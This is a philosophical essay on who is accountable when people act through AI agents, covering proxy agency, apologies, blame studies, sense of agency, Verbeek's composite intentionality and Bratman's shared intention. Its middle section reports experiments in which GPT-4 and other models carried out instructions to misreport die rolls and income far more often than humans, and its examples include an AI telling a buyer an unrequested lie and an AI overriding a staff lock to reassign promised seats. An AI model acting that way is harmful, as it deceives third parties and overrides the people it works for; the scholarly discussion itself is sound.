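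*Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability* (Blomberg 2024) discusses an example from Bazargan-Forward's book in which an athlete, Contender, hires Goon to maim her rival. Goon promises to do it and does. On Bazargan-Forward's view, the attack has the purpose of helping Contender win because that was her reason for ordering it, even if Goon doesn't know her reason. Contender is accountable for the attack having this purpose. She is also accountable for the attack itself, but on the ordinary ground that she caused it. If her reason changed before the attack, its purpose would change too, even if she could no longer reach Goon.

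Blomberg doubts that a person can be accountable for the purpose of someone else's act without a causal connection to it. Suppose Goon forgets the contract and maims the same woman because she insulted him in the street. Contender's reasons then don't explain the attack, and Blomberg sees no ground for holding her accountable for its purpose. In *Reasons and Luck*, Bernstein raises a similar objection with the case of a hitman who accepts two contracts on one politician, forgets the second, and kills the politician for the first client. Bazargan-Forward holds the second client accountable for the murder as well, and Bernstein worries that this would make far too many people accountable for outcomes they did nothing to cause.

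The critics have the stronger argument. If Tom's instruction to send the draft is lost from the AI's memory, and the AI later sends the same draft because someone else asked for it, the AI isn't acting for Tom. He is guilty of trying to break his promise, and perhaps of leaving the draft where others could get it.

Blomberg's alternative also suits AI better. In one of his examples, he phones a friend at 5:30 in the morning so that the friend won't miss a train. This gives the buzzing of the friend's phone the purpose of waking him, even though the phone has no reasons and has accepted no role. In the same way, Tom can give an AI's message the purpose of deceiving a buyer, whatever kind of thing the AI is.

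Neither version helps much with means that the AI chose. The purpose Vera supplies is the safe passage of a convoy, which is not wrong. The wrong is in the killing, and Bazargan-Forward relies on the same causal influence as everyone else to account for the act itself.

Several of these conditions don't require the executor to be a person. The principal can grant authority, set its limits and make the arrangement clear to third parties whatever the executor is. Bazargan-Forward doesn't require the executor to know the purpose of what it does, or even to act because of its promise. But on both Ludwig's and Garcia-Godinez's accounts, only an agent can accept a role. Neither account requires that agent to be a human being, and Garcia-Godinez allows a law firm to be a proxy, so an AI that could really accept a role might qualify.

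An executor can have a protected reason only if it can treat someone's word as a reason and set other reasons aside because of it. Himma (2024), in *The Nature of Authority*, holds that authoritative directives govern only personal beings who are rationally competent. If he is right, a deliberator has authority over an AI only when the AI is a person. *Divided Agency, Manipulation, and Regret* (2024) reports that Bazargan-Forward also thinks the deliberator's reasons affect how the act reflects on the executor's character, which presupposes that the executor has a character.

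An AI that isn't a person falls outside Bazargan-Forward's account as it stands, and outside proxy agency if it can't accept a role. This doesn't free the person who gives it orders from their own promises and prohibitions, because if the AI isn't a second agent, no other agent comes between that person and the act.

### Apologies and visits

Some duties have to be discharged in person. If Ben's friend is in hospital and Ben pays someone to sit with her, that may be kind, but Ben hasn't visited her. "Visit" works like "butter" in Ludwig's example. So a duty can be narrower than a prohibition. Vera would still violate the prohibition on killing if she had something else do it, but Ben can't discharge his duty to visit that way.

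Apologies are less simple, because people send them by letter, and companies and states have to deliver them through somebody. But an apology has to be for something in particular. Suppose Ben's AI handles his messages. The AI infers that he missed his sister's recital and sends her a graceful apology, which he never sees. If we treat this like trades made under a power of attorney, Ben is intentionally having his correspondence handled, but he hasn't intentionally apologised for missing the recital, and he may not even remember that there was one.

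This creates a problem for anyone who thinks that the AI is part of Ben. None of the authors above puts it this way, but the argument would run:

1. If the AI is part of Ben, then what it does for him is something he does.
2. So if it composed and sent an apology, Ben composed and sent an apology.
3. But Ben still owes his sister an apology.
4. So the AI isn't part of Ben.

The best reply is that the same thing happens with parts that everyone agrees are Ben's. If he mumbles "sorry" in his sleep, the word comes from his own brain and mouth, but his sister still hasn't had an apology, because he didn't recognise that he had wronged her or mean to make it up to her. An apology requires both, wherever the words come from. Ben can therefore be the source of an apologetic message and still owe the apology, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

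The reply also has a sensible result in the more common case. If Ben remembers the recital, feels bad about it, asks the AI for help with the wording, and reads the result before he sends it, he has apologised. Ferreira treats technology-mediated communication as co-produced by human and machine, and that may well be true of the wording. But the regret is still Ben's alone, as it would be if he had borrowed the words from a greetings card or a tactful friend.

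Visits work the same way. If Ben stood in the hospital corridor watching football on his phone, with one arm round the door of his friend's room, part of him would be in the room, but he wouldn't be visiting her. Putting his AI on a screen by her bed wouldn't count as a visit either, even if the AI were as much a part of him as his arm.

The reply works, but its defender has to admit that part of Ben can send an apology without Ben apologising. So even if an AI is part of someone, its conduct doesn't automatically count as that person's for every moral purpose. The argument doesn't apply to a view on which an AI extends a person only when that person controls it. Ben doesn't control an AI's apologies if he never sees them, so on that view the AI isn't extending him when it sends them.

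### Ana's three seats

Ana told the family that their seats were safe. Her promise was about the seats, not her own actions, so she committed herself to something close to what the prevention reading requires. If she orders the AI to give the seats to sicker passengers, she breaks the promise. If the AI gives them away under its standing rule and she could have locked them first, she breaks it by omission. In both cases the broken promise is hers, not the AI's, so she has a reason to control what the AI does.

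None of this requires the AI to be Ana's proxy. If the airline installed it, she may never have authorised it to do anything. Ludwig says something similar about a guardian whom a court appoints to manage a child's money. The guardian acts for the child, but the child isn't buying and selling through him. Unlike the child, Ana promised a result, so she has to care what happens to the seats, whoever moves them.

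The promise may be the airline's as well as hers. If the airline gave her the power to guarantee seats, it made the promise through her and has its own reason to stop its software from breaking the promise. If she had no such power, she went beyond her role, and on Garcia-Godinez's account the promise was hers alone. She would then owe the airline compensation for any damage the promise caused, and the airline might also be liable if it had failed to supervise her.

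Ana could also pass the restriction on. The IETF's *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), a draft internet standard, covers AI agents that act on a person's authority and delegate parts of the job to other agents. Each handover can only narrow that authority, and the conditions attached to it apply to every later agent in the chain. If Ana made "leave these three seats alone" one of the conditions, it would bind all of those agents, so the family would keep its seats even though none of the agents had promised them anything.

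Bazargan-Forward (2018) argues that we can give a proxy our permission to put extra weight on our own well-being, so that the proxy may save us from drowning instead of saving two strangers. Even if Ana could also hand over a permission to put extra weight on her brother's well-being, she couldn't have the AI move him up the list, because she has no such permission as an evacuation officer.

Finally, suppose three sicker passengers join the list while Ana is on the phone, and the AI gives them the family's seats within a second. Suppose also that nothing had warned her the AI could override a lock. She has a good excuse, but the family has lost the seats she told them were safe. The AI can search for three more seats faster than she can, but she still has to apologise to the family herself.

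## Do people treat what they do with an AI as their own act?

Tom asked his AI for a good price, and it told a lie he hadn't asked for. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested how often people take advantage of this kind of arrangement when they can make money from it. They used the die-roll task, a standard measure of honesty. A participant sees a die roll, reports the result and earns one US cent for each spot reported, so someone who rolls a 2 can make four extra cents by reporting a 6. Each participant had ten rolls.

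### Cheating through a machine

In the first study, 597 people either reported their own rolls or had a machine report for them. The machines took instructions in three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A machine that followed rules | Specified what to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
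| A machine trained on examples | Chose a set of example reports that was honest, partly inflated or all sixes | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, made delegation optional. About half of those who could delegate did so, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

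The 15% is close to the roughly 14% who would have counted as honest if participants had set the dial at random, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. But the participants weren't setting it at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated with the dial cheated as much as they could. The main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

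Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. The dial makes it easier to cheat without seeing oneself that way, since a participant can turn it towards profit without saying which rolls to lie about. But honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. Delegating seems to have made some of these people more willing to cheat, even though someone who tells a machine to report every 2 as a 6 has chosen the lie in advance and the machine only carries it out.

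People may not care much whether they delegate to a machine or a human. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for both a human agent and a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two sets. In a fourth study, a tax game, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their earnings, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machines to declare 82.9%, a small but statistically significant difference. So most of the effect in the first two studies probably comes from delegating the task and not having to ask for cheating explicitly, rather than from a special attitude to AI.

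The agents themselves differed much more. When instructed to cheat fully in the die-roll task, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time, even though the humans could earn a bonus for complying. In the tax game, the rates were 26% and 61%. Although instructed to declare no income, 35% of both the human and the machine agents declared all of it. The gap in compliance arose because many of the humans hid only part of the income, which the machine agents rarely did.

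Köbis and colleagues also found high compliance in the other models they tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so current AI agents may comply at quite different rates. The most effective safeguard was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that explicitly prohibited misreporting the rolls. General reminders about fairness and integrity were less effective.

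There is little direct evidence that people feel less bound by the rule against lying when an AI tells the lie, although their behaviour is consistent with that explanation. Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, among other things, and found no clear pattern in the answers.

Even if people feel less bound, it doesn't follow that they are. Many people find it easier to lie by email than face to face, but few of us would conclude that lying by email is less wrong. The experiments offered people money to cheat and recorded what they did, but didn't ask them what they thought was permissible. How people act when they are paid to cheat and have a comfortable way of doing so is poor evidence of what morality allows. If most people sincerely judged that cheating by dial was acceptable, that would be some evidence for a weaker constraint, at least for philosophers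 who test moral principles against considered judgements. Those philosophers would still have to explain why a dial should make a moral difference.

### Who gets the blame

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) examines how observers assign blame when a human and a machine, each acting autonomously, both contribute to a harm. Across three studies, 628 participants read about such cases in driving, medicine and military decision-making. They put more blame on whichever of the two had violated a norm, and it made no difference whether that was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

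This trade-off is odd if each agent answers for its own violations. Suppose Tom and his AI both lie to the same buyer. The AI's lie doesn't make Tom's half as bad, because there is no fixed amount of guilt for them to share. Perhaps the participants were partly judging how much each agent had contributed to the harm, which can more plausibly be divided.

In four studies reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), people read about a two-member team that had mishandled loan applications at a bank, for example by discriminating against applicants. The human employee's partner was either another person or an AI, and the researchers did not specify who was at fault. Participants then divided responsibility between the two on sliders from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more responsibility for the employee. In some versions,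 they had to imagine being the employee.

| Study | Participants | Who the employee was | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | The participant | 48 | 41 |
| 2, serious harm | 602 across both versions | Someone else | 65 | 51 |
| 2, minor harm | | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | 296 | The participant | 59 | 48 |
| 4, observer's view | 601 across both versions | Someone else | 64 | 55 |
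| 4, employee's view | | The participant | 56 | 45 |

In every comparison, people assigned more responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI, even when they were that human themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues found this effect in all four studies, though they did not preregister them. They attribute it to people seeing the AI as less autonomous, but in the second study this perception accounted for less than half of the average difference (about 5 of 12 points). They also tested whether people took the blame because working with an AI threatened their self-worth, and found no evidence for that.

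The two sets of results can be reconciled. If people know who broke the rule, they blame that agent. If they don't, they seem to look for whoever had more freedom to act differently, and they think that was the human. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports an earlier study, with almost 5,000 respondents, that fits this fairly well. When only one of the two drivers, human or car, made a mistake, people blamed that driver more. When both did, they blamed the human more. On these findings, the family that lost its seats would probably blame Ana more than the AI, and she might well blame herself, even though she had a good excuse.

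None of this evidence shows whether people think a composite can do wrong. In Nyilasy and colleagues' stories, an investigation had already found the team responsible. Participants then used a slider to divide that responsibility between the members, so they had no way to blame the team itself or the bank. People do blame parties outside the pair when they can. Lima et al. (2023) found that they assign a lot of blame to both the developers and the users of algorithms that cause harm. A better test would ask participants to rate separately how much they blame the employee, the AI, the team and the bank, without making the ratings add up to a fixed total. A high rating for the team would show that people regard it as blameworthy, though they could be mistaken.

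### The feeling of having done it

The *sense of agency* is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Psychologists often measure it by asking people how strongly they feel they caused something. They also use *intentional binding*, an effect on the perception of time. If someone deliberately presses a key and hears a tone shortly afterwards, the gap between the two tends to seem shorter than it was. Many researchers take this as a sign that the person feels, without having to think about it, that she produced the tone.

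Automation often weakens people's sense of agency. Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, describe a flight simulator experiment in which people felt less responsible for an avoidance manoeuvre the more the autopilot helped. But they describe a game with a delayed response in which help increased the sense of agency. The computer ignored only the player's wrong commands, so what happened on the screen was closer to what the player intended.

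In the second experiment in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), 50 people played a game in which a ghost moved left or right, winning or losing ten points. In one condition, the player pressed an arrow key, the computer said "left" or "right" to match, and the ghost moved that way. In the other, the player pressed the spacebar and the computer picked a direction at random.

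The gap between the key press and the computer's voice seemed shorter to players than it was, which suggests they felt they had produced the voice command. There was no such effect for the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement, whichever key they had pressed. An earlier experiment with 36 people had a similar result. But when Didion and colleagues asked who had caused the movement, players mostly said that they had caused it if they had chosen the direction, and that they hadn't if the computer had chosen it.

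The missing effect is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the second gap was between two events produced by the computer, not by the player. The players' explicit answers are more useful. They resemble the difference between Tom ordering a lie and Tom asking for a good price, in that people consider an outcome theirs when they specified it, and much less so when they only started the process. This may also partly explain why the profit dial was so attractive, though a ghost's points are very different from a moral decision.

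Some psychologists have suggested that working alongside someone can produce a feeling of "we" that replaces the feeling of "I". This would be the nearest thing in experience to a composite. In one well-known experiment, two people pressed a key together to produce a tone, and both showed intentional binding regardless of who had gone first. *Sense of agency in joint action* (Le Besnerais, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reviewed this experiment and many others and found no evidence that the feeling of "I" disappears. When people moved in synchrony, for instance, they felt that they influenced each other, but their sense of controlling their own movements didn't decline. Le Besnerais and colleagues think that each partner has a feeling of agency for both people's actions, and that these two feelings are linked.

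They also report that binding disappeared when a computer or robot replaced the human partner, even for the participant's own contribution. However, in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) found no significant difference in average binding between students acting alone, with another student and with a computer. Each of the 46 students did all three, pressing virtual buttons with a motorised arm that controlled a cursor. In the joint versions, the cursor stayed halfway between the two partners' positions, and each student could feel the partner's pull. Yet on a scale from −3 to +3, the students rated their agency at 2.57 alone, 0.24 with another student and −2.24 with the computer.

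Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the effects of a movement. If they are right, it was never a good test for a shared "we". The ratings are informative, but they don't show that people dislike sharing control with machines in general. The computer picked a button at random, never switched to another and dragged the student's hand towards it, so a human partner who behaved that way might have scored just as badly. The human pairs also tended to settle into a leader and a follower, with the leader usually reporting more agency. In a study of a humanoid robot, *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022) found that people did feel some agency over the robot's actions, and that this feeling was stronger in people more inclined to attribute intentions to robots.

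Even if a future experiment did find a complete merging of "I" into "we" between a person and an AI, it wouldn't show that the two had become a single holder of reasons. A soldier on parade may feel at one with his platoon, but if he has promised his daughter to be home on Friday, the platoon hasn't promised her anything. It is also possible that Ana feels nothing when the AI reassigns a seat, even though she and the AI are running the desk together.

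The machines in these agency experiments were also much simpler than an AI agent that forms a plan and proposes it. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, argues that researchers have focused on whether people feel in control of outcomes and bodily movements, and have neglected whether people feel that a decision was theirs. Generative AI makes that second question harder to ignore. Ana could press the button for every reassignment, see each passenger moved as she expected, and feel fully in control, even though the AI had decided who would fly.

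## Whose intention is at work when a person acts through technology?

When an AI chooses a passenger and Ana presses the button that moves him, the intention at work could be hers, the AI's, or one they have only together. The French philosopher and sociologist Bruno Latour thought that even a gun and the person holding it can form a new actor, with a goal that neither had before.

### The citizen and the gun

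Latour's *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (1999) discusses the American gun-control slogan "guns kill people" and the National Rifle Association's (NRA's) reply, "people kill people". The gun-control slogan suggests that carrying a gun changes someone, so a citizen who would otherwise just have been angry may become a killer. The NRA's slogan suggests that the gun only makes a killing quicker, and that everything else depends on who is holding it. Latour rejects both because they treat the person and the gun as having fixed characters before they come together.

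In Latour's own version, someone wants revenge but isn't strong enough to take it, so he gets a gun. He may then do what he had planned, or having the gun may change his goal from injuring his enemy to killing him. Latour calls this change of goals *translation* and the resulting actor a "citizen-gun". He thinks actions belong to whole associations of people and things, just as flying belongs to the US Air Force rather than to its B-52s, and that everything involved must share responsibility.

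The change of goal is believable. FutureLearn's *What can we learn from Latour?*, a University of Twente course text, gives his milder example of a speed bump. A driver who ought to slow down for the sake of people nearby slows down to protect her suspension instead. The bump has replaced an agent-neutral reason with one that refers to her own car. But the driver has this new reason, just as the gunman has the new desire to kill. Both examples are better evidence that things change people than that people and things form new actors.

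Latour's new actor would also be awkward to treat as the holder of agent-relative reasons, because Latour doesn't much mind how many actors there are. He says that an overhead projector hardly exists for anyone while a lecture is going well, but becomes many separate parts when it breaks down and the repairers open it up. He is equally willing to replace the gunman with a whole class of unemployed people or with unconscious motives. That may be a good way to study technology, but applying the principle that each agent should keep its own promises requires knowing where one agent stops and the next begins.

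### Two meanings of intentionality

Philosophers use "intentionality" in two ways. In ethics, it usually means the ability to form intentions to act. In *phenomenology*, the study of experience from the point of view of the person who has it, it means being directed at something. Peter-Paul Verbeek (2008) explains in *Cyborg intentionality* that whenever we see or think, we see or think something. When Ana reads her waiting list, she is directed at the names on it, even if she doesn't yet intend to do anything about them.

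In later work, Verbeek argues that forming intentions depends on directedness, since people have to interpret the world before deciding how to act in it. The converse doesn't follow, because something might be directed at the world, at least in a loose sense, without intending anything.

Verbeek builds on four relations between people and technology that the American philosopher Don Ihde described. In Ihde's schemes, an arrow stands for human directedness, a dash for an unspecified connection, and brackets for things that belong together.

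| Relation | Scheme | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (human − technology) → world | Someone looks through her glasses without noticing them |
| Hermeneutic | human → (technology − world) | She reads a thermometer and works out that it is cold outside |
| Alterity | human → technology (− world) | She deals with a cash machine |
| Background | human (− technology − world) | The air conditioning hums while she works |

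### Mediated, hybrid and composite intentionality

Verbeek uses the term "cyborg intentionality" for directedness that technology partly makes possible, and he distinguishes three types. *Mediated intentionality* is human directedness that works through a device or against the background of one. It covers all of Ihde's relations except alterity. If a woman phones her mother, for example, the scheme is:

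> (woman − telephone) → mother

When a woman talks to her mother on the telephone, her awareness is directed at her mother and not at the telephone, but the telephone makes her experience her mother as a voice without a face.

In *hybrid intentionality*, the human and the technology merge physically, which Verbeek marks with a slash:

> (human/technology) → world

One of Verbeek's examples is a microchip implanted to improve a visually impaired person's sight. With glasses, we can still distinguish what the wearer contributes to the experience from what the lenses contribute. He thinks we can't do this with the chip, so the person and the chip form a new entity that isn't entirely human. Even so, the promises someone made before the operation still bind him afterwards, as with Hanson's cyclist who later drives a car.

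*Composite intentionality* adds the technology's own directedness to the human's. Verbeek replaces the dash in Ihde's hermeneutic scheme with a second arrow:

> human → (technology → world)

A technology is directed, in Verbeek's sense, when it picks out some aspects of reality and not others. A sound recorder picks up background noise that a human listener would ignore. The Dutch photographer Wouter Hooijmans takes landscapes by starlight with the shutter open for several hours, so the picture shows only things that last, not passing animals or ripples on a lake. The camera is directed at the landscape in a way no human eye could be, and the viewer is directed at the result. Verbeek also describes a more inventive variety, *constructive intentionality*. The artists De Realisten combine stereoscopic photographs of identically shaped objects in different materials, such as wood and bronze,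 into a realistic three-dimensional image of something that has no counterpart in everyday life.

Verbeek uses "composite" to describe a kind of directedness, not an agent. Someone looking at one of Hooijmans's photographs isn't acting jointly with the camera.

### Where an AI agent fits

Ana's AI doesn't belong to just one of these types. If she uses it to recall a passenger's name and barely notices it, it works like her glasses. If she talks a problem over with it, she is in an alterity relation, and she may feel, as *Noosemia* (2025) describes, that the machine has grasped what she was thinking. *Co-Disclosing the Computer* (2026) argues that each interaction with a language model determines what the computer is at that moment, such as a calculator or a collaborator. Her relation to the AI may therefore change several times in an afternoon.

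The composite scheme fits best when she reads the AI's ranked list:

> Ana → (AI → passengers)

The AI detects medical need, much as a thermometer detects temperature, but does not register whose brother anyone is. It also constructs a ranking that did not exist before. Ana then sees the passengers through that ranking, and may see three low-priority names where she would otherwise have seen a family she had made a promise to.

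None of the schemes fits well when the AI reseats people while Ana is on the phone. The background relation is the closest of Ihde's four, but it describes technology like an air conditioner, which doesn't make decisions such as who flies. FutureLearn's *Verbeek's theory of technological mediation* adds a relation of *immersion*, written "I ↔ technology/world", for surroundings that sense and respond to people, such as a hospital bed that detects when a patient has fallen out. But the bed responds to the person using it, while Ana's AI acts on other people. The arrows in these schemes show what someone or something is directed at, not who made a decision.

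They also don't show whether the AI intends anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Grindrod's argument that a language model's words refer to things because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the model uses the mapping intentionally. There is much better reason to attribute intentions to an AI agent that divides a job into steps and changes its plan when one fails than to a camera. But that reason is the agent's planning, not a directedness that the camera has too.

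### Composite responsibility

Redaelli (2022) applies Verbeek's idea to AI in *Composite Intentionality and Responsibility for an Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that because AI systems adapt and make decisions autonomously, the intentionality of a person working with one results from their association and is more than the sum of two parts. One of his examples is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The software learns from earlier decisions, so it may steer a judge towards discrimination that its designers never intended.

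Redaelli also proposes a notion of *composite responsibility*. Applying it would mean considering every party involved, including the technology, and treating responsibility as shared among the people who develop and use AI. It would also mean tracing harmful interactions between machines back to the humans who programmed, produced and used those machines. He favours views such as Hanson's extended agency, which hold the whole association of human and machine responsible. Yet he denies that the machine has any moral or legal responsibility, and says that humans alone are responsible for choosing the data that train it.

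These claims are hard to reconcile unless "composite" describes how a responsibility arises rather than who has it. On that reading, Redaelli is probably right. Because of the software, the judge has something new to watch for, and the people who chose the data also bear some responsibility. But all the responsible parties are human beings, and the judge and the software do not form a further party that could owe the defendant anything.

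### Two objections

Some phenomenologists object that this approach still gives technology too small a role. Ihde's schemes have two poles, the human and the world, and always attach the technology to one of them. Verbeek's composite scheme gives the technology an arrow, but puts it inside the brackets, as part of what the human is directed at. These critics want technology to have its own pole. Some brain stimulators, for example, detect abnormal signals, correct them and send data to other machines without the patient noticing.

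AI agents make this objection more pressing, since they can work while their users sleep. But accepting it makes a composite agent harder to believe in, because a technology with its own pole looks more like a second party than like half of a single one.

Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, think that Verbeek gives technology far too large a role. They reconstruct his argument as follows:

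1. Technologies actively help to shape people's existence and experience.
2. Humans and technologies no longer exist separately.
3. Technologies have intentionality.
4. So moral agency is distributed over humans and technologies.

Peterson and Spahn reject all three premises. They accept that technologies affect us, but say that whoever designs or sells them is the active party. Taken literally, the second premise is false, because a solar-powered satellite could outlast humanity by decades. Verbeek may mean that technology influences how we understand ourselves and the world, but the Pope also has this influence on many people, and they still exist separately from him.

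Verbeek supports the third premise with an example from Ihde. A fountain pen makes people write slowly, which gives them time to think about each sentence, while a word processor makes it easy to rewrite. Peterson and Spahn agree that the pen influences writing but deny that this influence is intentionality. A man-made path through an Alpine valley also encourages people to go one way rather than another, but it has no intentions. Peterson extended the point to natural objects in a 2012 symposium on Verbeek's work, introduced by Selinger's *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*. The Matterhorn gives climbers experiences they couldn't otherwise have, so by Verbeek's standard it would have intentionality too.

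The claim that only designers are active is harder to defend now, since no designer decided to take these three seats from this family. The Alpine path is still a good objection because it shows that directedness alone establishes little. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) holds that moral agency also requires normative understanding and accountability, and that AI has neither. Anyone who disagrees must appeal to more than directedness. Redaelli replies that Peterson and Spahn misread Verbeek, who never credited technologies with an intention to act, only with the power to direct people's actions. That is fair to Verbeek, but making a promise requires an intention to bind oneself, which the power to direct other people's actions doesn't supply.

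Peterson also asks what it would mean for a person and a gun to be a moral agent. When someone is shot, Verbeek locates agency in the two together, but he doesn't want to deny the importance of human responsibility. Peterson infers that a single shot must then have two agents behind it, the person and the person-with-the-gun. He grants that a utilitarian could tell the person-with-the-gun to do as much good as possible. But virtue ethics is about how an agent should live, and it is odd to say that a person-with-a-gun has a life. Promises and family ties, which Peterson doesn't discuss, raise the same difficulty, since a newly formed agent would start out with neither.

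### Is moral agency spread over people and things?

Verbeek says that his critics have misunderstood him. In *Some Misunderstandings About the Moral Significance of Technology* (2014), a chapter in Kroes and Verbeek's collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, he agrees that things don't have moral agency by themselves, but he thinks that humans don't either. On his view, moral agency results from interactions between people and things, and only those who have already separated the two would ask whether a thing could be a moral agent.

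Verbeek's main example is obstetric ultrasound. A scan measures features such as the fold at the back of a fetus's neck, and so presents an unborn child as a possible patient. If it reveals a serious condition, the parents may have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. They can't avoid responsibility by refusing the scan, because refusing has become a decision too. Verbeek adds that nobody developed ultrasound to change how people decide about abortion.

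This account explains convincingly how a technology can change what people are responsible for, but it is less convincing about who the moral agent is. A girl's accent results from her interactions with her parents, her friends and the television, but it is entirely hers. Similarly, the scanner helps to bring about the parents' decision, but it is still their decision about their child. Verbeek seems to rely on this in his reply to Peterson in the symposium, where he says that people can take responsibility for actions that technology has mediated and can develop a critical relation to its influence. It is hard to see how they could do this unless they were already agents.

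In the symposium, van de Poel also points out that even if a person and a technology have agency together, it doesn't follow that the technology has any, just as a leg can't think merely because it belongs to someone who can. Verbeek replies that things can share in moral agency without being moral agents. But van de Poel notes that laws and social structures also shape what people do, and that we can judge those laws and structures morally without calling them agents. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, similarly proposes treating artefacts as moral factors, a category that seems to cover everything the scanner does.

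An AI can be an important moral factor. *An absurdist ethics of AI* (2025) points out that we may blame a driver who hits someone running across a motorway much less than a pedestrian who carelessly knocks someone over, partly because the car's speed and restricted side view made the person hard to see. Ana might have a similar excuse if her screen showed only priority scores and she gave away the family's seats without realising whose they were. Verbeek's approach helps explain how that could happen, and suggests that the airline could fix the problem by redesigning the screen to show what staff have promised as well.

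A good AI agent could also find the promise in Ana's messages and warn her before she broke it, but it would be tracking the promise as Ana's. For the promise to be the pair's as well, some subject would have to be able to recognise it as its own and regard the family as people it had given its word to. In Ihde's and Verbeek's schemes, only the person could do that, with or without an implant.

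## Can a person and an AI share an intention?

An AI agent that makes plans is a better candidate for a partner than a camera or scanner. Ana and her AI might run the desk together as two agents, much as two people might paint a house together. Most philosophers who write about acting together explain it by a shared intention, but they disagree about what that is. Whether a person and an AI could share an intention is an open question, and Synthese's *Artificial Joint Intentionality*, a call for papers with a deadline in July 2026, invited philosophers to work on it.

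The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Shared Agency* introduces the problem with an example from the philosopher John Searle. People scattered about a park run to a shelter when it starts to rain. On another occasion, dancers make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers are running to the shelter together, but an observer couldn't tell this from the movements alone.

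It can be equally hard to tell whether AI agents share an intention. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes language-model agents, each with its own task and access to a memory store that nobody had told them was shared. Agents that saw another agent's entry in a list almost always went on to read something another agent had written (in 213 of 215 test worlds in one implementation and 280 of 286 in the other). The agents succeeded jointly only through the store. But the paper points out that none of this establishes that they intended to coordinate, and they may have been more like the people caught in the rain.

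### Bratman's conditions

Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds shared intention out of the ordinary plans of individuals. He imagines planning to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan is incomplete, since he hasn't worked out how to get from the airport to her house, but he already needs to buy a ticket and can't plan to be in Paris at the same time. The plan is also fairly stable, because he won't reconsider it without new information. Someone who never gets round to the means to his ends, or whose plans can't all succeed together, is irrational in a familiar way.

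Now suppose that two people share an intention to travel to Boston together. According to Bratman, the following is enough:

- Each intends that they travel to Boston together.
- Each intends that they do so partly by way of the other's intention, which rules out locking the other in the boot of the car.
- Each intends that they do so by way of plans that mesh, and by responding to each other along the way.
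- Each one's intention will persist, other things equal, if and only if the other's does.
- All of this is largely out in the open between them.

If these intentions lead them to travel together, with each responding to the other, they are acting together. Bratman leaves open whether people could also act together in some other way.

### Does the AI intend that "we" do it?

An AI can share an intention only if it has intentions. In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) uses an undemanding test, which requires an agent to have representations of its environment, goals, and a capacity to act when the two don't match. The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero passes this test. Intentions in Bratman's sense must also organise later planning. But in *Acting with AI*, a paper on legal liability, Yao (2026) describes agents that break an instruction into subgoals, choose tools, check the results and revise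 their approach, which is much of what Bratman says plans do.

Yao nevertheless holds that current AI systems don't form intentions about what "we" will do and create only a "functional illusion" of shared activity. The only work Yao cites for this claim about current systems is from 2004, so it is weak support. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can treat an AI's conduct as intentional for particular purposes without making the AI a person. This may be sensible law, but it isn't evidence of what the AI intends.

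Even an AI with intentions might intend only that the job gets done. Suppose Ana goes home and the AI carries on seating passengers as before, without registering that anything is missing. Its aim was probably that the passengers have seats, and Ana was one of the means. Using the word "we" in its messages wouldn't show that it intended more than this, though leaving the word out wouldn't count for much either, since Bratman allows the more complicated parts of a shared intention to be implicit in someone's dispositions, such as a tendency to be annoyed with oneself for letting a partner down.

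There is also a puzzle about how anyone can intend that *we* do something. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, David Velleman pointed out that I can intend only what I take to be mine to settle, and if we are acting together, your part is yours to settle. Bratman answers that I can still intend that we act if I can be confident that you will intend it too, partly because I do. Ana can often be confident of this easily, because she can set the AI going. The AI can't settle what Ana will do, but it can predict it. If it prepares forty boarding passes for her signature, it relies on her to sign them, perhaps as someone planning a day at the beach relies on the sun. The hard question is whether it treats her as a partner or only as something to predict.

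### Meshing plans

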